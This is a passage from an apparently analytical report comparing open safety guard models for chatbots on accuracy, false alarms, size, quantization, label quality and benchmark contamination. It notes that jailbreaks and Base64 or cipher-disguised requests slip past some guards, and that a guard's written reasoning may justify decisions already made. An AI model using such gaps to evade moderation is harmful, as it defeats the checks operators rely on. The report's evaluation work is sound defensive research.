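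Qwen3Guard also does poorly on disguised text. Some TRACE prompts hide the request in a cipher or an encoding such as Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. Qwen3Guard's F1 on these prompts is 44% at 8B, 25% at 4B and 2% at 0.6B. Even the largest model is too weak to rely on, and the smallest detects almost none of these requests. Decoding such text before it reaches the guard would be an easy precaution.

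*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) helps check whether size itself causes these gaps. It reports that larger models moderated better overall on about 184,000 items of text, images, audio and video. The balanced score, which combines catching harm, passing harmless content and resisting misleading cues, ranged from 32.3 for a general model with 3 billion parameters to 91.9 for one with 311 billion. However, the comparison mixes models from different makers, most of them never trained as guards.

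The benchmark also includes two guard families, OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni, whose makers trained them from the same pair of general models, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and 7B. This shows what happens to the size gap after training:

| Model | Harmless content, 3B → 7B | Ordinary harmful content, 3B → 7B | Jailbreaks, 3B → 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, untrained as a guard | 34.5 → 94.8 | 83.8 → 77.9 | 76.8 → 70.0 |
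| OmniGuard | 96.5 → 97.0 | 71.0 → 73.6 | 61.1 → 60.6 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni | 73.8 → 73.5 | 88.5 → 90.1 | 74.9 → 80.3 |

All figures are scores out of 100. Without guard training, the 3B model flags about two-thirds of harmless content. When the researchers replaced harmful inputs with meaningless placeholders, such as blank images and silent audio, it still flagged 87% of the placeholders as unsafe on average, while OmniGuard-3B flagged none. Training removes most of the difference between the two sizes, and it also mattered far more than size for gpt-oss-safeguard. The larger GuardReasoner-Omni still scores 5 points higher on jailbreaks, so the extra parameters help somewhat against deliberate attacks.

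### No written reasoning

Most of the guards discussed so far are decoders, the type of model behind chatbots. A decoder processes text from left to right, so its representation of each token can draw only on earlier tokens, and it answers by generating more tokens. An encoder's representation of each token can draw on the whole text. The encoder condenses the text into a list of numbers, which a small final layer turns into a label. Such an encoder can't write an explanation, but it needs only one pass over the text.

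Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, used both types to test whether reasoning makes a guard more accurate. Na started with the reasoning guard GuardReasoner and its public training set of 127,465 examples, each with the correct labels and a written argument for them. Na trained one copy of a small Llama model to produce the argument and then the labels, and another to produce only the labels. The data and training schedule were otherwise the same, so any difference in accuracy should come from the reasoning.

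Na repeated this with an older model, T5, and also trained LeanGuard, an encoder with 395 million parameters. LeanGuard predicts whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the AI refused. The F1 figures below are averages over these three tasks across public benchmarks.

| Model | Parameters | With reasoning | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, trained by Na | 1.24B | 81.35% | 81.42% |
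| T5, trained by Na | 220M | 72.97% | 80.02% |
| GuardReasoner-1B, as released | 1.24B | 82.05% | – |
| GuardReasoner-3B, as released | 3B | 82.50% | – |
| LeanGuard | 395M | – | 82.90% |

The two Llama results are nearly identical and are the study's strongest evidence, because only the reasoning differs between them. T5 does much worse with reasoning, but Na treats that result as secondary because T5 may be bad at writing a long argument and staying on track. LeanGuard's small lead over GuardReasoner could come from its newer base model, but the result shows that a model less than a third the size of GuardReasoner-1B can match it on these tests.

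Na estimates that LeanGuard needs about 100 times less computation than the reasoning guard, using this formula:

$$\frac{\text{cost of reasoning guard}}{\text{cost of encoder}} \gtrsim (T+1)\times\frac{1.24}{0.395}$$

$T$ is the number of tokens the guard writes, about 100. The formula assumes that the guard reprocesses the whole input for each new token, which serving software normally avoids with a KV cache. If computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens processed, a 512-token input with 100 tokens of reasoning takes the larger guard about four times as much computation as LeanGuard. The difference in waiting time is probably much greater, because the larger guard has to write those 100 tokens one after another.

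Na also looked for signs that the guard had decided before it reasoned. Sampling the reasoning again and taking a majority vote changed the final label on only about 5% of inputs. This is weak evidence, because reasoning that did determine the label could also give consistent results. In a more telling test, Na trained a simple classifier to read the verdict from the model's internal state at the end of the reasoning, then applied it to the state near the beginning. The classifier's average confidence that the text was harmful was about 0.67 at both points. Much of the written reasoning therefore seems to justify a decision the model has already made, which is another reason not to rely on it as an audit record.

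Na also tested how much mistakes in the training labels harm LeanGuard, by corrupting a random share of the labels and retraining the model. F1 fell from 83.0% with the original labels to 82.2% with 10% corrupted, 81.5% with 20% and 80.6% with 30%. T5, trained on labels only, fell from 80.0% to 75.4% over the same range. LeanGuard's small drop is encouraging for an organisation whose staff label examples in a hurry. But Na didn't run this test on a reasoning guard, so it doesn't show which type copes better. Random errors are also the easiest kind to tolerate, because they partly cancel out. If a law firm's reviewers all misunderstood the same rule, the guard would learn their mistake.

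LeanGuard's advantage is clearest when false alarms have to be rare. When each guard's threshold is set to flag 1% of safe items, LeanGuard catches 44.8% of harmful items and the reasoning guard catches 10.1%. If those rates held for the organisation in the first section, with 99,000 safe and 1,000 harmful messages a day, both guards would produce 990 false alarms, but LeanGuard would catch 448 harmful messages and the reasoning guard 101. The reasoning guard does worse because, as in Reflection's test, reasoning pushes nearly all of its scores close to 0 or 1. Rescaling the scores would not help, because it leaves their order unchanged. LeanGuard still misses more than half the harmful items at this setting.

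Na offers two explanations for the main result. Current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to improve scores, or moderation may never have needed reasoning. Most of these benchmarks test one broad question, whether a text is harmful, which an encoder can usually answer without reasoning. Na expects reasoning to be more useful for policies with several steps or interacting rules, which the study did not test.

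Lin and colleagues tested how well Qwen3-8B, a general model, enforced new rules for an online shop. Its F1 was 0.49 when it answered immediately and 0.92 when it reasoned first. When the rules widened or narrowed existing categories, reasoning raised its F1 from 0.07 to 0.71. The 8B version of YuFeng-XGuard, which the team had trained on changing rules, scored 0.91 and 0.75 on the two tests without reasoning first. Reasoning can help a lot with unfamiliar rules, but training on many different rules can provide much of the same benefit. These are the developers' own tests, and it is unclear whether this training would work on policies with as many exceptions as SafePyramid's.

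Whether a guard should explain before it labels also depends on how it was trained. Lin and colleagues compared the two orders. After ordinary training on examples, giving the label first scored higher in all eight groups of tests. After reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct labels, giving the explanation first scored higher in six of the eight, mostly by less than a point. The main exception was multilingual prompts, where it scored 79.3% against 76.5%. Na tested only guards that had learned from written arguments, so a guard trained by reinforcement learning might do better than those did. For ordinary English moderation, though, the likely gain looks too small to justify waiting for the explanation.

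LeanGuard recognises only the kinds of harm in its training labels, and its main result uses at most 512 tokens of input. That limit is enough for benchmarks, where prompts are short or the harmful part comes early. But a medical record could easily have something important on its tenth page, so the operator would have to split it into pieces and check each one.

Another family of small encoders, Opir, lets the operator change the labels. In *Opir*, Stepanov and Smechov (2026), of the AI companies Knowledgator and Wordcab, give the model a list of candidate labels along with the text, and the model scores how well each label fits. An operator can add a category without retraining, although a short label can't express a rule with exceptions.

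Opir was compared with other guards on 12 tests using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe items. The delays in the table are medians for texts of 1,024 tokens.

| Guard | Average macro F1 | Median delay | Texts per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 (8B) | 80.6% | 98 ms | 62 |
| Opir, largest version | 80.5% | 26 ms | 51 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 79.0% | 309 ms | 24 |
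| Qwen3Guard-8B | 74.6% | 91 ms | 65 |
| Opir-edge-multilang | 72.0% | 16 ms | 307 |
| Opir-edge | 62.4% | 9 ms | 499 |

The largest Opir model almost ties with NVIDIA's guard, partly because its training data includes parts of the Aegis 2.0 and WildGuard training sets, and four of the 12 tests come from those two families. Without these four, Opir averages 75.8% and NVIDIA's guard 78.9%. Opir-edge, built on an encoder with 32 million parameters, loses far more accuracy than you would expect from the drop between Qwen3Guard-8B and 0.6B. It is much faster than the others, but few organisations would accept a macro F1 of 62% to save a fraction of a second.

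Stepanov and Smechov did not record the hardware, so their speed figures are useful only for comparing guards with each other. A guard that answers one request quickly may not have the capacity to handle many at once. The largest Opir answers a single request almost four times as fast as NVIDIA's 8B guard, but NVIDIA's guard processes more texts per second. The two ran on different serving software, which may explain this.

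### Fewer bits

Measurements of quantized guard models are hard to find. Meta released a 4-bit version of its 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 in 2024, but the 2026 studies described here all test general models. These studies are relevant because most guards are general models with extra training, but the evidence is indirect, since rounding may affect a guard's one-word label differently from a chatbot's full answer.

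Storing a model at 8 bits looks fairly safe. *Silent Alarm* (2026) measured how well signals inside several models separate dangerous prompts from harmless ones, which is close to a guard's job. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. At 8 bits, it changed by less than 0.011 in every model. At 4 bits, recognition of danger weakened in some Qwen models, but Google's Gemma-9B was notably stable.

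*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) came to a similar conclusion about medical use. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions hardly changed at 8 bits, but at 4 bits the loss ranged from zero to 19.7%. Neither a model's size nor medical training predicted the loss, and the worst result came from a model trained for medicine. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy on medical questions better than any other model, but its refusal rate for harmful medical requests fell the most, by 17.8%. A hospital that tested only its compressed model's accuracy on medical questions could miss a serious loss of safety.

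The direction of the change is also hard to predict. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) tested small chat models on harmless prompts, including some written to look like jailbreaks. At 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B refused more of the jailbreak-like prompts and Qwen3-4B refused fewer. If guards behave the same way, 4-bit storage could make one guard raise more false alarms and another miss more harmful messages. An operator would need to test the compressed guard on both safe and harmful messages, because it could look better than the original on either set alone.

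The compression method can matter as much as the number of bits. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), Google's Gemma-7B gave safe answers to 92.9% of a set of English jailbreak prompts at full precision. Three compression methods, AWQ, GPTQ and FP8, kept the rate within one percentage point of that figure. A fourth, SmoothQuant, made 99.8% of the outputs invalid. A failure that severe is easy to notice unless the software around the guard treats an unreadable label as "safe".

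Many local operators will have to choose between a smaller guard at higher precision and a larger one at lower precision. By the first section's rule of thumb, Qwen3Guard-4B at 8 bits and Qwen3Guard-8B at 4 bits each need 4.8 GB, so either would fit in the 6 GB left over on that section's example server. For English prompts, the 4B model at 8 bits is the safer choice, because the larger model's advantage is less than a point and 4-bit storage could easily cancel it. For Arabic prompts, the larger model leads by 3.6 points at full precision, so it is worth testing whether that lead survives at 4 bits.

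## An independent test of fourteen open guards

Many of the scores so far come from companies that make guards. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ran 14 open guards made by other organisations on the same 79,331 items. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, with 4 billion parameters, caught 84% of the unsafe items but also wrongly flagged nearly half of the safe ones. OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-safeguard caught 25% of the unsafe items. Most of the items are half-sentences from web pages, labelled by a tool that detects rude comments, so the test mostly measures how closely each guard agrees with that tool.

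### Building the benchmark

The three researchers, from the AI company Domyn, combined four public datasets. HarmBench and StrongREJECT contain harmful requests that test whether an AI model refuses. BeaverTails contains question-answer pairs that people labelled for harm. RealToxicityPrompts contains sentences from the web with machine-generated toxicity scores.

The researchers kept only items that fell under eight kinds of harm: violence, hate speech, harassment, sexual content, suicide and self-harm, profanity, threats, and health misinformation. They took the broad category of "safety" from a risk framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but defined the eight kinds themselves. This excluded cybercrime, weapons, disinformation, financial crime and privacy violations, among others. A bank or hospital would probably worry more about fraud and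 leaked records than about profanity, but the benchmark doesn't measure how well a guard detects fraud or leaks.

| Source | Items before filtering | Items kept | Safe | Unsafe | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 | 103 | 0 | 103 | All count as unsafe |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 154 | 0 | 154 | All count as unsafe |
| BeaverTails | 27,186 | 11,553 | 0 | 11,553 | Human judgment |
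| RealToxicityPrompts | 99,442 | 67,521 | 35,938 | 31,583 | Toxicity score above 0.5 |

All of the safe items and 73% of the unsafe ones come from RealToxicityPrompts. HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which most resemble what a malicious user would type into a chatbot, supply only 257 (0.6%) of the unsafe items.

### Recall and false alarms

Harsh and colleagues rank the guards by recall, on the grounds that missing harmful content is worse than flagging safe content. They do not list false-alarm rates, but these follow from the recall and precision figures:

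$$\text{false-alarm rate}=\frac{43{,}393\times\text{recall}}{35{,}938}\times\left(\frac{1}{\text{precision}}-1\right)$$

The two large numbers are the counts of unsafe and safe items. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged about 10,790 unsafe items. With a precision of 80.7%, it must also have flagged about 2,580 safe ones, or 7% of the 35,938 safe items. The table's last column gives this percentage for each guard, and the last row shows what a guard would score if it flagged everything.

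| Guard | Parameters | Recall | Precision | F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 4B | 84.0% | 68.8% | 75.6% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | 8B | 77.3% | 74.9% | 76.1% | 31% |
| WildGuard | 7B | 73.8% | 72.9% | 73.4% | 33% |
| MD-Judge | 7B | 70.9% | 73.2% | 72.0% | 31% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 8B | 68.8% | 76.8% | 72.6% | 25% |
| DynaGuard | 8B | 66.6% | 77.2% | 71.5% | 24% |
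| DuoGuard | 0.5B | 63.6% | 76.1% | 69.3% | 24% |
| EthicalEye | 270M | 60.3% | 67.1% | 63.5% | 36% |
| PoliteGuard | 110M | 58.7% | 56.9% | 57.8% | 54% |
| GuardReasoner | 3B | 51.1% | 74.0% | 60.4% | 22% |
| ShieldGemma | 2B | 45.5% | 82.2% | 58.6% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 33.3% | 78.5% | 46.8% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20B | 24.9% | 80.7% | 38.0% | 7% |
| MetaHateBERT | 110M | 15.8% | 65.4% | 25.4% | 10% |
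| *Flag everything* | – | 100% | 54.7% | 70.7% | 100% |

The paper also contains a diagram of correct and incorrect labels for each guard. It shows the same 46% as the tables for Qwen3Guard, but 21% for gpt-oss-safeguard, where the tables give 7%. The 7% is more likely to be right, because it is consistent with the precision, accuracy and ROC-AUC in the tables, whereas the diagram implies a precision of only 59%.

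Ranking by recall alone favors guards that flag more of everything. A guard that flagged every item would rank first, and it would also have a higher F1 than eight of the 14 guards. PoliteGuard, for example, is a small Intel classifier that judges whether a text is polite, and the researchers counted "impolite" as unsafe. It flagged 59% of the unsafe items and 54% of the safe ones, which is not much better than flagging at random, but it still ranks above Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard.

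NVIDIA's Nemotron guard has the best claim to first place because it leads on F1, accuracy, ROC-AUC and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes into account true and false positives and true and false negatives. Qwen3Guard ranks fifth on the Matthews coefficient. At the table's false-alarm rates, the organisation in the first section, with its 99,000 safe messages a day, would get about 45,500 false alarms a day from Qwen3Guard and about 30,900 from Nemotron. Real office messages would probably produce far fewer, because the safe items in this benchmark are unusually close to being unsafe.

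### What the labels measure

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built *RealToxicityPrompts* to test whether language models would continue an ordinary sentence with something offensive. They took sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, cut each one in half, and used the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as the prompt. They scored both halves with Perspective API, a tool from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw for rating online comments. Perspective counts a comment as toxic if it is so rude or unreasonable that it would probably drive others out of the conversation. Few of the fourteen guards were built to enforce that rule, and nobody wrote these half-sentences as requests to a chatbot.

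Perspective scores a text separately for attributes such as insult, threat and profanity. For each of seven attributes, Harsh and colleagues averaged the scores of an item's two halves, and they labelled the item unsafe if the highest average was above 0.5. But they gave the guards only the first half, the prompt. If the first half scores 0.2 for insult and the second 0.9, the average is 0.55 and the item counts as unsafe, so a guard that passes the harmless prompt is counted as missing an unsafe item. If the first half scores 0.9 and the second 0.05, the average is 0.475 and the item counts as safe, so a guard that flags the insult is counted as raising a false alarm.

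This is probably common, since Gehman and colleagues found that toxicity was usually confined to one half of the sentence. Averaging a high score with a low one also produces many results near the middle. According to the researchers' counts at different thresholds, 56% of the 67,521 items from RealToxicityPrompts scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and 79% of those labelled safe scored above 0.3. The benchmark therefore contains few plainly harmless texts, so its false-alarm rates are a poor guide to those in an office whose staff mostly ask about schedules and spreadsheets.

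Raising the labelling threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 reduces the share of items that count as unsafe from 79% to 32%, and Qwen3Guard's precision from 90% to 43%. The top three guards keep their order at every threshold from 0.3 to 0.7, so their ranking by recall is more trustworthy than their scores. Harsh and colleagues justify 0.5 partly by saying that F1 peaks there, but Qwen3Guard's F1 is higher at 0.4 (82.2%) than at 0.5 (75.6%).

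There is some evidence that Perspective's scores match human judgment. Three of the RealToxicityPrompts researchers judged 100 web documents and found 88% agreement with the tool. But whole documents are easier to judge than half-sentences, and the check doesn't show how well the tool handles cases near the threshold. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) also argues that a score of 0.5 has no stable meaning. Jigsaw adjusted the scores using a dataset that was half toxic, so they don't correspond to how severe a text is or how common such texts are. In early versions, sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because they named an identity.

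The scores also changed over time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) ran the same RealToxicityPrompts texts through Perspective again in February 2023. The number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676 because Jigsaw had retrained its model. If the guard benchmark uses the scores published in 2020, as it appears to, many of its "unsafe" items would no longer qualify. Nobody will be able to check this after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the service's last day. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that researchers can still study them.

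BeaverTails has human labels, but they also fit this test imperfectly. *CourtGuard* (2026), a work on adapting guards to new policies, points out that these labels describe a question together with its answer, so a harmful question followed by a refusal can count as safe. The reverse case matters here because an innocent question with a harmful answer counts as unsafe, and a guard that reads only the question cannot detect the harm.

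Even a modest number of wrong labels can change a comparison between guards. GuardReasoner's developers asked three people to relabel a sample of items that the guard, one of the 14 tested, had apparently misjudged on other public benchmarks. According to *GuardReasoner* (2025), correcting these labels raised the average F1 of the guard's 8-billion-parameter version on prompts from 81.1% to 89.9%, while Llama Guard 3 gained less than a point. The correction favoured GuardReasoner, because the developers reviewed only that guard's errors and the annotators could read its explanations. But it does suggest that some of the errors counted in published scores are mistakes in the benchmarks' labels.

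### Qwen3Guard's third label

Qwen3Guard's first place depends on how the researchers treated its "controversial" label. They used strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe. In loose mode, recall drops from 84.0% to 46.8% and Qwen3Guard falls to tenth place, but precision rises from 68.8% to 89.1% and the false-alarm rate falls from 46% to about 7%.

The published figures imply that Qwen3Guard labelled about 30,200 items controversial, or 38% of the benchmark. Around 16,150 of these were unsafe and 14,050 were safe, so strict mode adds almost one false alarm for every extra harmful item it catches. Harsh and colleagues consider this worthwhile for safety-critical systems, and it may be if someone has time to review the flags. If a clinic automatically blocked every controversial message, its staff would probably look for ways around the guard.

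Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard on 23,539 Polish posts from the forum Wykop.pl, some of which moderators had removed. Counting the model's "controversial" label as unsafe raised F1 from 26% to 62%, but also raised the false-alarm rate from 7.8% to 46.8%. Swearing and insults, which were common in the posts moderators left up, probably caused many of these false alarms.

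Loose mode also allows a fairer comparison with gpt-oss-safeguard, because both guards then raise false alarms on about 7% of safe items. Qwen3Guard catches 46.8% of the unsafe items, and gpt-oss-safeguard catches 24.9%. Qwen3Guard still agrees with this benchmark's labels much better, but the gap shrinks from 59 points to 22.

### Which harms the guards missed

The table shows recall for each kind of harm, starting with the one that the guards found easiest on average.

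| Harm | Average of 14 | Qwen3Guard | Nemotron | EthicalEye | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 78% | 97.7% | 93.1% | 41.6% | 81.5% | 61.3% |
| Violence | 71% | 98.0% | 95.6% | 18.6% | 80.7% | 36.5% |
| Hate speech | 62% | 89.2% | 70.8% | 48.3% | 32.8% | 34.1% |
| Sexual content | 59% | 89.1% | 83.0% | 77.5% | 29.7% | 26.8% |
| Health misinformation | 57% | 82.2% | 73.8% | 21.5% | 57.4% | 22.0% |
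| Harassment | 54% | 77.8% | 75.9% | 89.5% | 18.6% | 22.9% |
| Profanity | 51% | 76.3% | 85.0% | 92.3% | 12.1% | 8.6% |
| Threats | 43% | 72.6% | 61.2% | 44.2% | 20.5% | 11.4% |

Threats are the hardest category, and even Qwen3Guard misses more than a quarter of them. This doesn't show that guards are bad at recognising threats in general, because the threat items come mainly from RealToxicityPrompts, and "threat" was the attribute whose scores changed most when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the texts. Half a sentence from a news report about a shooting might score high for threat without threatening anyone. Suicide and self-harm, the easiest category, comes entirely from BeaverTails and has only 173 items. The order of the categories may therefore reflect the source datasets more than the harms.

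Harsh and colleagues offer a different explanation for Llama Guard 4. It missed about 19% of what they call explicit harm and 83% of implicit harm, and they suspect that it matches keywords without understanding meaning. But the 83% is the average miss rate for harassment, profanity and threats. A guard that relied on keywords should easily catch profanity, and Llama Guard 4 missed 88% of it. A simpler explanation is that Meta's list of 14 hazards has no category for swearing or ordinary insults, so Llama Guard 4 was right to pass them under its own rules.

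EthicalEye, a toxicity classifier with 270 million parameters, has the opposite profile. It leads all 14 guards on harassment and profanity. It caught 71% of the unsafe items in RealToxicityPrompts, behind only Qwen3Guard and Nemotron, but 7% of the HarmBench requests. It ranks eighth overall, yet an office that relied on it would have almost no protection against a politely worded request for help with violence.

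### Why gpt-oss-safeguard scored so low

Because gpt-oss-safeguard follows the operator's policy, its recall depends on that policy as well as on the model. In the benchmark's appendix, Harsh and colleagues write only that they used "NIST category-specific policy prompts". They do not print the prompts, and NIST's framework contains no moderation rules that they could have copied. It is also unclear whether the guard received all eight policies for each item or only the one for the item's assigned category. If it received only one, it would have only the threat policy for an insult that Perspective had scored highest as a threat. It would correctly pass the insult, but the benchmark would count a miss.

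Noisy labels cannot explain the whole result, though. For an item to average above 0.7, both halves must score at least 0.4, so the first half should contain something toxic for the guard to detect. The benchmark includes 7,562 such items from RealToxicityPrompts. Based on the published recall figures, gpt-oss-safeguard caught about 27% of them, Llama Guard 4 about 29% and Qwen3Guard about 89%. The first two evidently let through a lot of text that most people would call rude, though their policies may allow it.

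On BeaverTails, gpt-oss-safeguard caught 36% of the unsafe items, compared with 63% for Llama Guard 4 and 95% for Qwen3Guard. This result is harder to excuse because all three guards faced the same mismatch between questions and answers. gpt-oss-safeguard caught 81% of the requests in HarmBench and 83% in StrongREJECT, but several other guards caught all or nearly all of them.

The guards caught more harm in some other tests. In Reflection's evaluation, described earlier, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 66% of harmful requests while flagging at most 5% of safe ones. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 had 63.6% recall for harmful requests across a different group of public benchmarks, almost twice the 33.3% here. Wu and colleagues found that both guards had considerably higher precision than recall on the TRACE benchmark. The tendency to miss harm more often than they raise false alarms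 is therefore not limited to this benchmark, but a miss rate of 75% probably does not apply to ordinary requests.

ShieldGemma is less consistent. It has the highest precision of the 14 guards here but a recall of only 45.5%. On TRACE, its recall was much higher than its precision. An operator can't assume that a guard that over-flags in one test will do so in another.

GuardReasoner's low rank is also uncertain. Its makers trained it to write out its reasoning before giving a label, but Harsh and colleagues used a simplified prompt and asked for one word. They also report two different overall miss rates for it, 49% in the main results and 39% in the appendix.

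### Is a larger guard safer?

Harsh and colleagues report a weak positive correlation between recall and the logarithm of model size ($r = 0.21$, $p = 0.48$), although they refer to an inverse correlation between size and performance and summarise one of their findings as "Larger is not safer". If size and recall were unrelated, samples of 14 guards would show a correlation at least this strong nearly half the time.

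The test therefore doesn't establish whether larger guards perform better. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.36 to 0.67, a range from a moderate disadvantage for large guards to a strong advantage. The result also depends heavily on individual guards. The correlation falls to −0.13 without MetaHateBERT, a small classifier that detects only hate speech, and rises to 0.64 without the two largest guards, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard.

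Even a precise correlation would not isolate the effect of size, because the 14 guards also differ in their training data, their rules and what their makers designed them to detect. Llama Guard 4 has three times as many parameters as Qwen3Guard, but its definition of harm is also narrower for this benchmark's purposes. The size figures are also questionable. The main table lists DynaGuard at 8 billion parameters, but the appendix lists it at 4 billion. gpt-oss-safeguard, the largest guard in the test, uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token, fewer than Qwen3Guard.

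The researchers suggest that makers of larger guards may train them to avoid false alarms. That is possible, but this test cannot separate that explanation from a difference in rules. Comparisons within one family, such as those in the previous section, are better evidence of the effect of size, and they mostly found a modest advantage for larger versions. The 14-guard test shows only that a buyer cannot tell from parameter counts alone which of two makers' guards will catch more.

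### Public scores and new material

All four datasets in the benchmark were public before many of these guards were released, so some guards may have trained on the test items, a problem called contamination. Such a guard may have memorized the answers, which would make its score a poor measure of how it will classify new messages.

The clearest recent example is a small Polish guard outside the group of 14. Górski and colleagues, who developed it, planned to test it on PL-Guard, a public set of 900 texts with careful human labels, but found 899 of those texts in their own training data. Someone had included the test set as a training source, presumably because its labels were so good. The guard's F1 for detecting unsafe texts was 99.7% on PL-Guard, but only 56% to 67% on four other public sets after the team had removed any texts that matched the training data.

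The team excluded the PL-Guard result and published the audit, which few guard makers do. Their check looked for identical texts, ignoring capitalization and spacing, so it would miss paraphrases and translations. Outside evaluators usually cannot run even this simple check because makers often keep their training data private.

A weaker form of overlap is common and easier to see. Several public datasets have separate training and test portions, and a guard may be trained on one and scored on the other. GuardReasoner was trained on the training portions of WildGuard, Aegis, BeaverTails and ToxicChat, and its makers tested it partly on sets from the same families. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) trains and tests a newer guard in the same way. The guard learns the style of the prompts and where the annotators drew the line, even though it does not see the test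 items in training. *Safety-Flag* (2026) notes that each of the public sets it combines reflects the policy of its source. A hospital's messages come from none of these sources, so these scores probably overstate how well the guard will do there.

The 14-guard benchmark has this problem too. It draws on BeaverTails, and Harsh and colleagues don't say which portion they used or report checking for overlap. GuardReasoner caught 82% of the BeaverTails items and seven other guards caught more, so any benefit it got from training on that dataset was not dramatic. Qwen3Guard flagged all 103 HarmBench requests but only 84 of the 154 from StrongREJECT, while five other guards flagged all 154. Earlier exposure to HarmBench could explain this gap, but so could a fault in how the researchers ran the model or read its output.

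Newly written prompts are a more direct test. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91% on public prompts to 34% on 145 new ones, while Granite Guardian 3.2 5B's fell only from 56% to 50%. The margin of error on the new set was about 8 points. Qwen3Guard's 57-point drop is far too large to be sampling error, but it doesn't prove contamination, because the new prompts may also be harder or different in other ways. The cause matters less to an operator, since either way the public score was a poor guide to accuracy on new prompts.

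The safest comparison uses messages that have never been on the internet. An organisation could have its own staff write the messages and label them by its own rules. For a guard that catches about 80% of harmful messages, about 250 harmful examples would measure that rate with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The organisation would also need at least as many ordinary safe messages, because a guard's false-alarm rate on web insults is a poor guide to its rate on discharge summaries.

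## Guards and general models judged on the same items: Safety-Flag

The guard model WildGuard caught 89% of the harmful items in a 2026 study that used English benchmarks, and 23% in another that used Chinese answers to disguised questions. When results differ this much between tests, comparing a guard's score on one test with a general model's score on another shows very little about which is better. A useful comparison has both models judge the same items, scores them against the same labels, and includes enough safe items to expose a model that flags everything.

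*Safety-Flag*, by Yibo Hu of the Illinois Institute of Technology, tests four guards and nine general models on the same items. The best small guard was about as accurate as the best general model. But the models in the study are fairly old, and in some newer comparisons off-the-shelf guards do much worse than general models.

### The items and the models

Hu took 198 to 200 items from each of seven public datasets, about half of them harmful:

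- BeaverTails has questions with answers.
- WildGuard and Aegis, which share their names with two of the guards, consist mainly of prompts, some of them jailbreaks.
- XSTest mixes harmless questions that sound dangerous with ones that really are.
- ToxiChat has conversations from Reddit (it is not the ToxicChat set of earlier sections).
- ToxiGen has statements about social groups.
- Ethics describes everyday actions that are either acceptable or wrong.

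Each general model had to answer (A) to flag an item or (B) to pass it and state its confidence from 1 to 10. The guards used their own formats.

Hu kept the original datasets' labels. As a check, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabelled 150 items. Their agreement with the dataset labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.89 and 0.87. On the 25 Aegis items it fell to 0.68 and 0.61, but the two models agreed with each other at 0.91, so some of the Aegis labels may be wrong.

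### False alarms against misses

The table shows the general models' results over all seven datasets, with F1 averaged over harmful and safe items.

| General model | Macro F1 | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.863 | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.853 | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.843 | 5.7% | 24.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.824 | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.813 | 16.5% | 20.8% |
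| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.793 | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.733 | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.639 | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.443 | 84.8% | 7.7% |

Qwen2.5-32B and gpt-5.4-mini are effectively tied on accuracy, because with about 1,400 items each model's score has a standard error of about 0.9 points. But Qwen2.5-32B raises nearly twice as many false alarms as gpt-5.4-mini, which misses more than twice as many harmful items. Hu calls a model's tendency toward one kind of mistake its error direction. This tendency is most extreme in Llama-3.1-8B, which flags 85% of safe items, and OLMo-2-7B, which misses 54% of harmful ones.

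Part of this comes from the order of the answer options in the prompt. When Hu swapped the options on three of the datasets so that (A) meant "pass", Llama's average false-alarm rate fell from 88% to 37%, while its miss rate rose only from 7% to 11%. On the Ethics items, OLMo's miss rate fell from 80% to 2%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. Llama evidently tends to choose the first option and OLMo the second. Anyone using a general model as a guard should test both orders before attributing the errors to the model itself.

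Qwen2.5-32B's result is encouraging for local use. The model ran in quantized form on four of the seven datasets, and by the first section's rule of thumb it needs about 19 GB at 4 bits. But the study does not compare it with the best models of late 2026. The two OpenAI models are small versions, the open general models came out between 2023 and early 2025, and the four guards came out in 2024.

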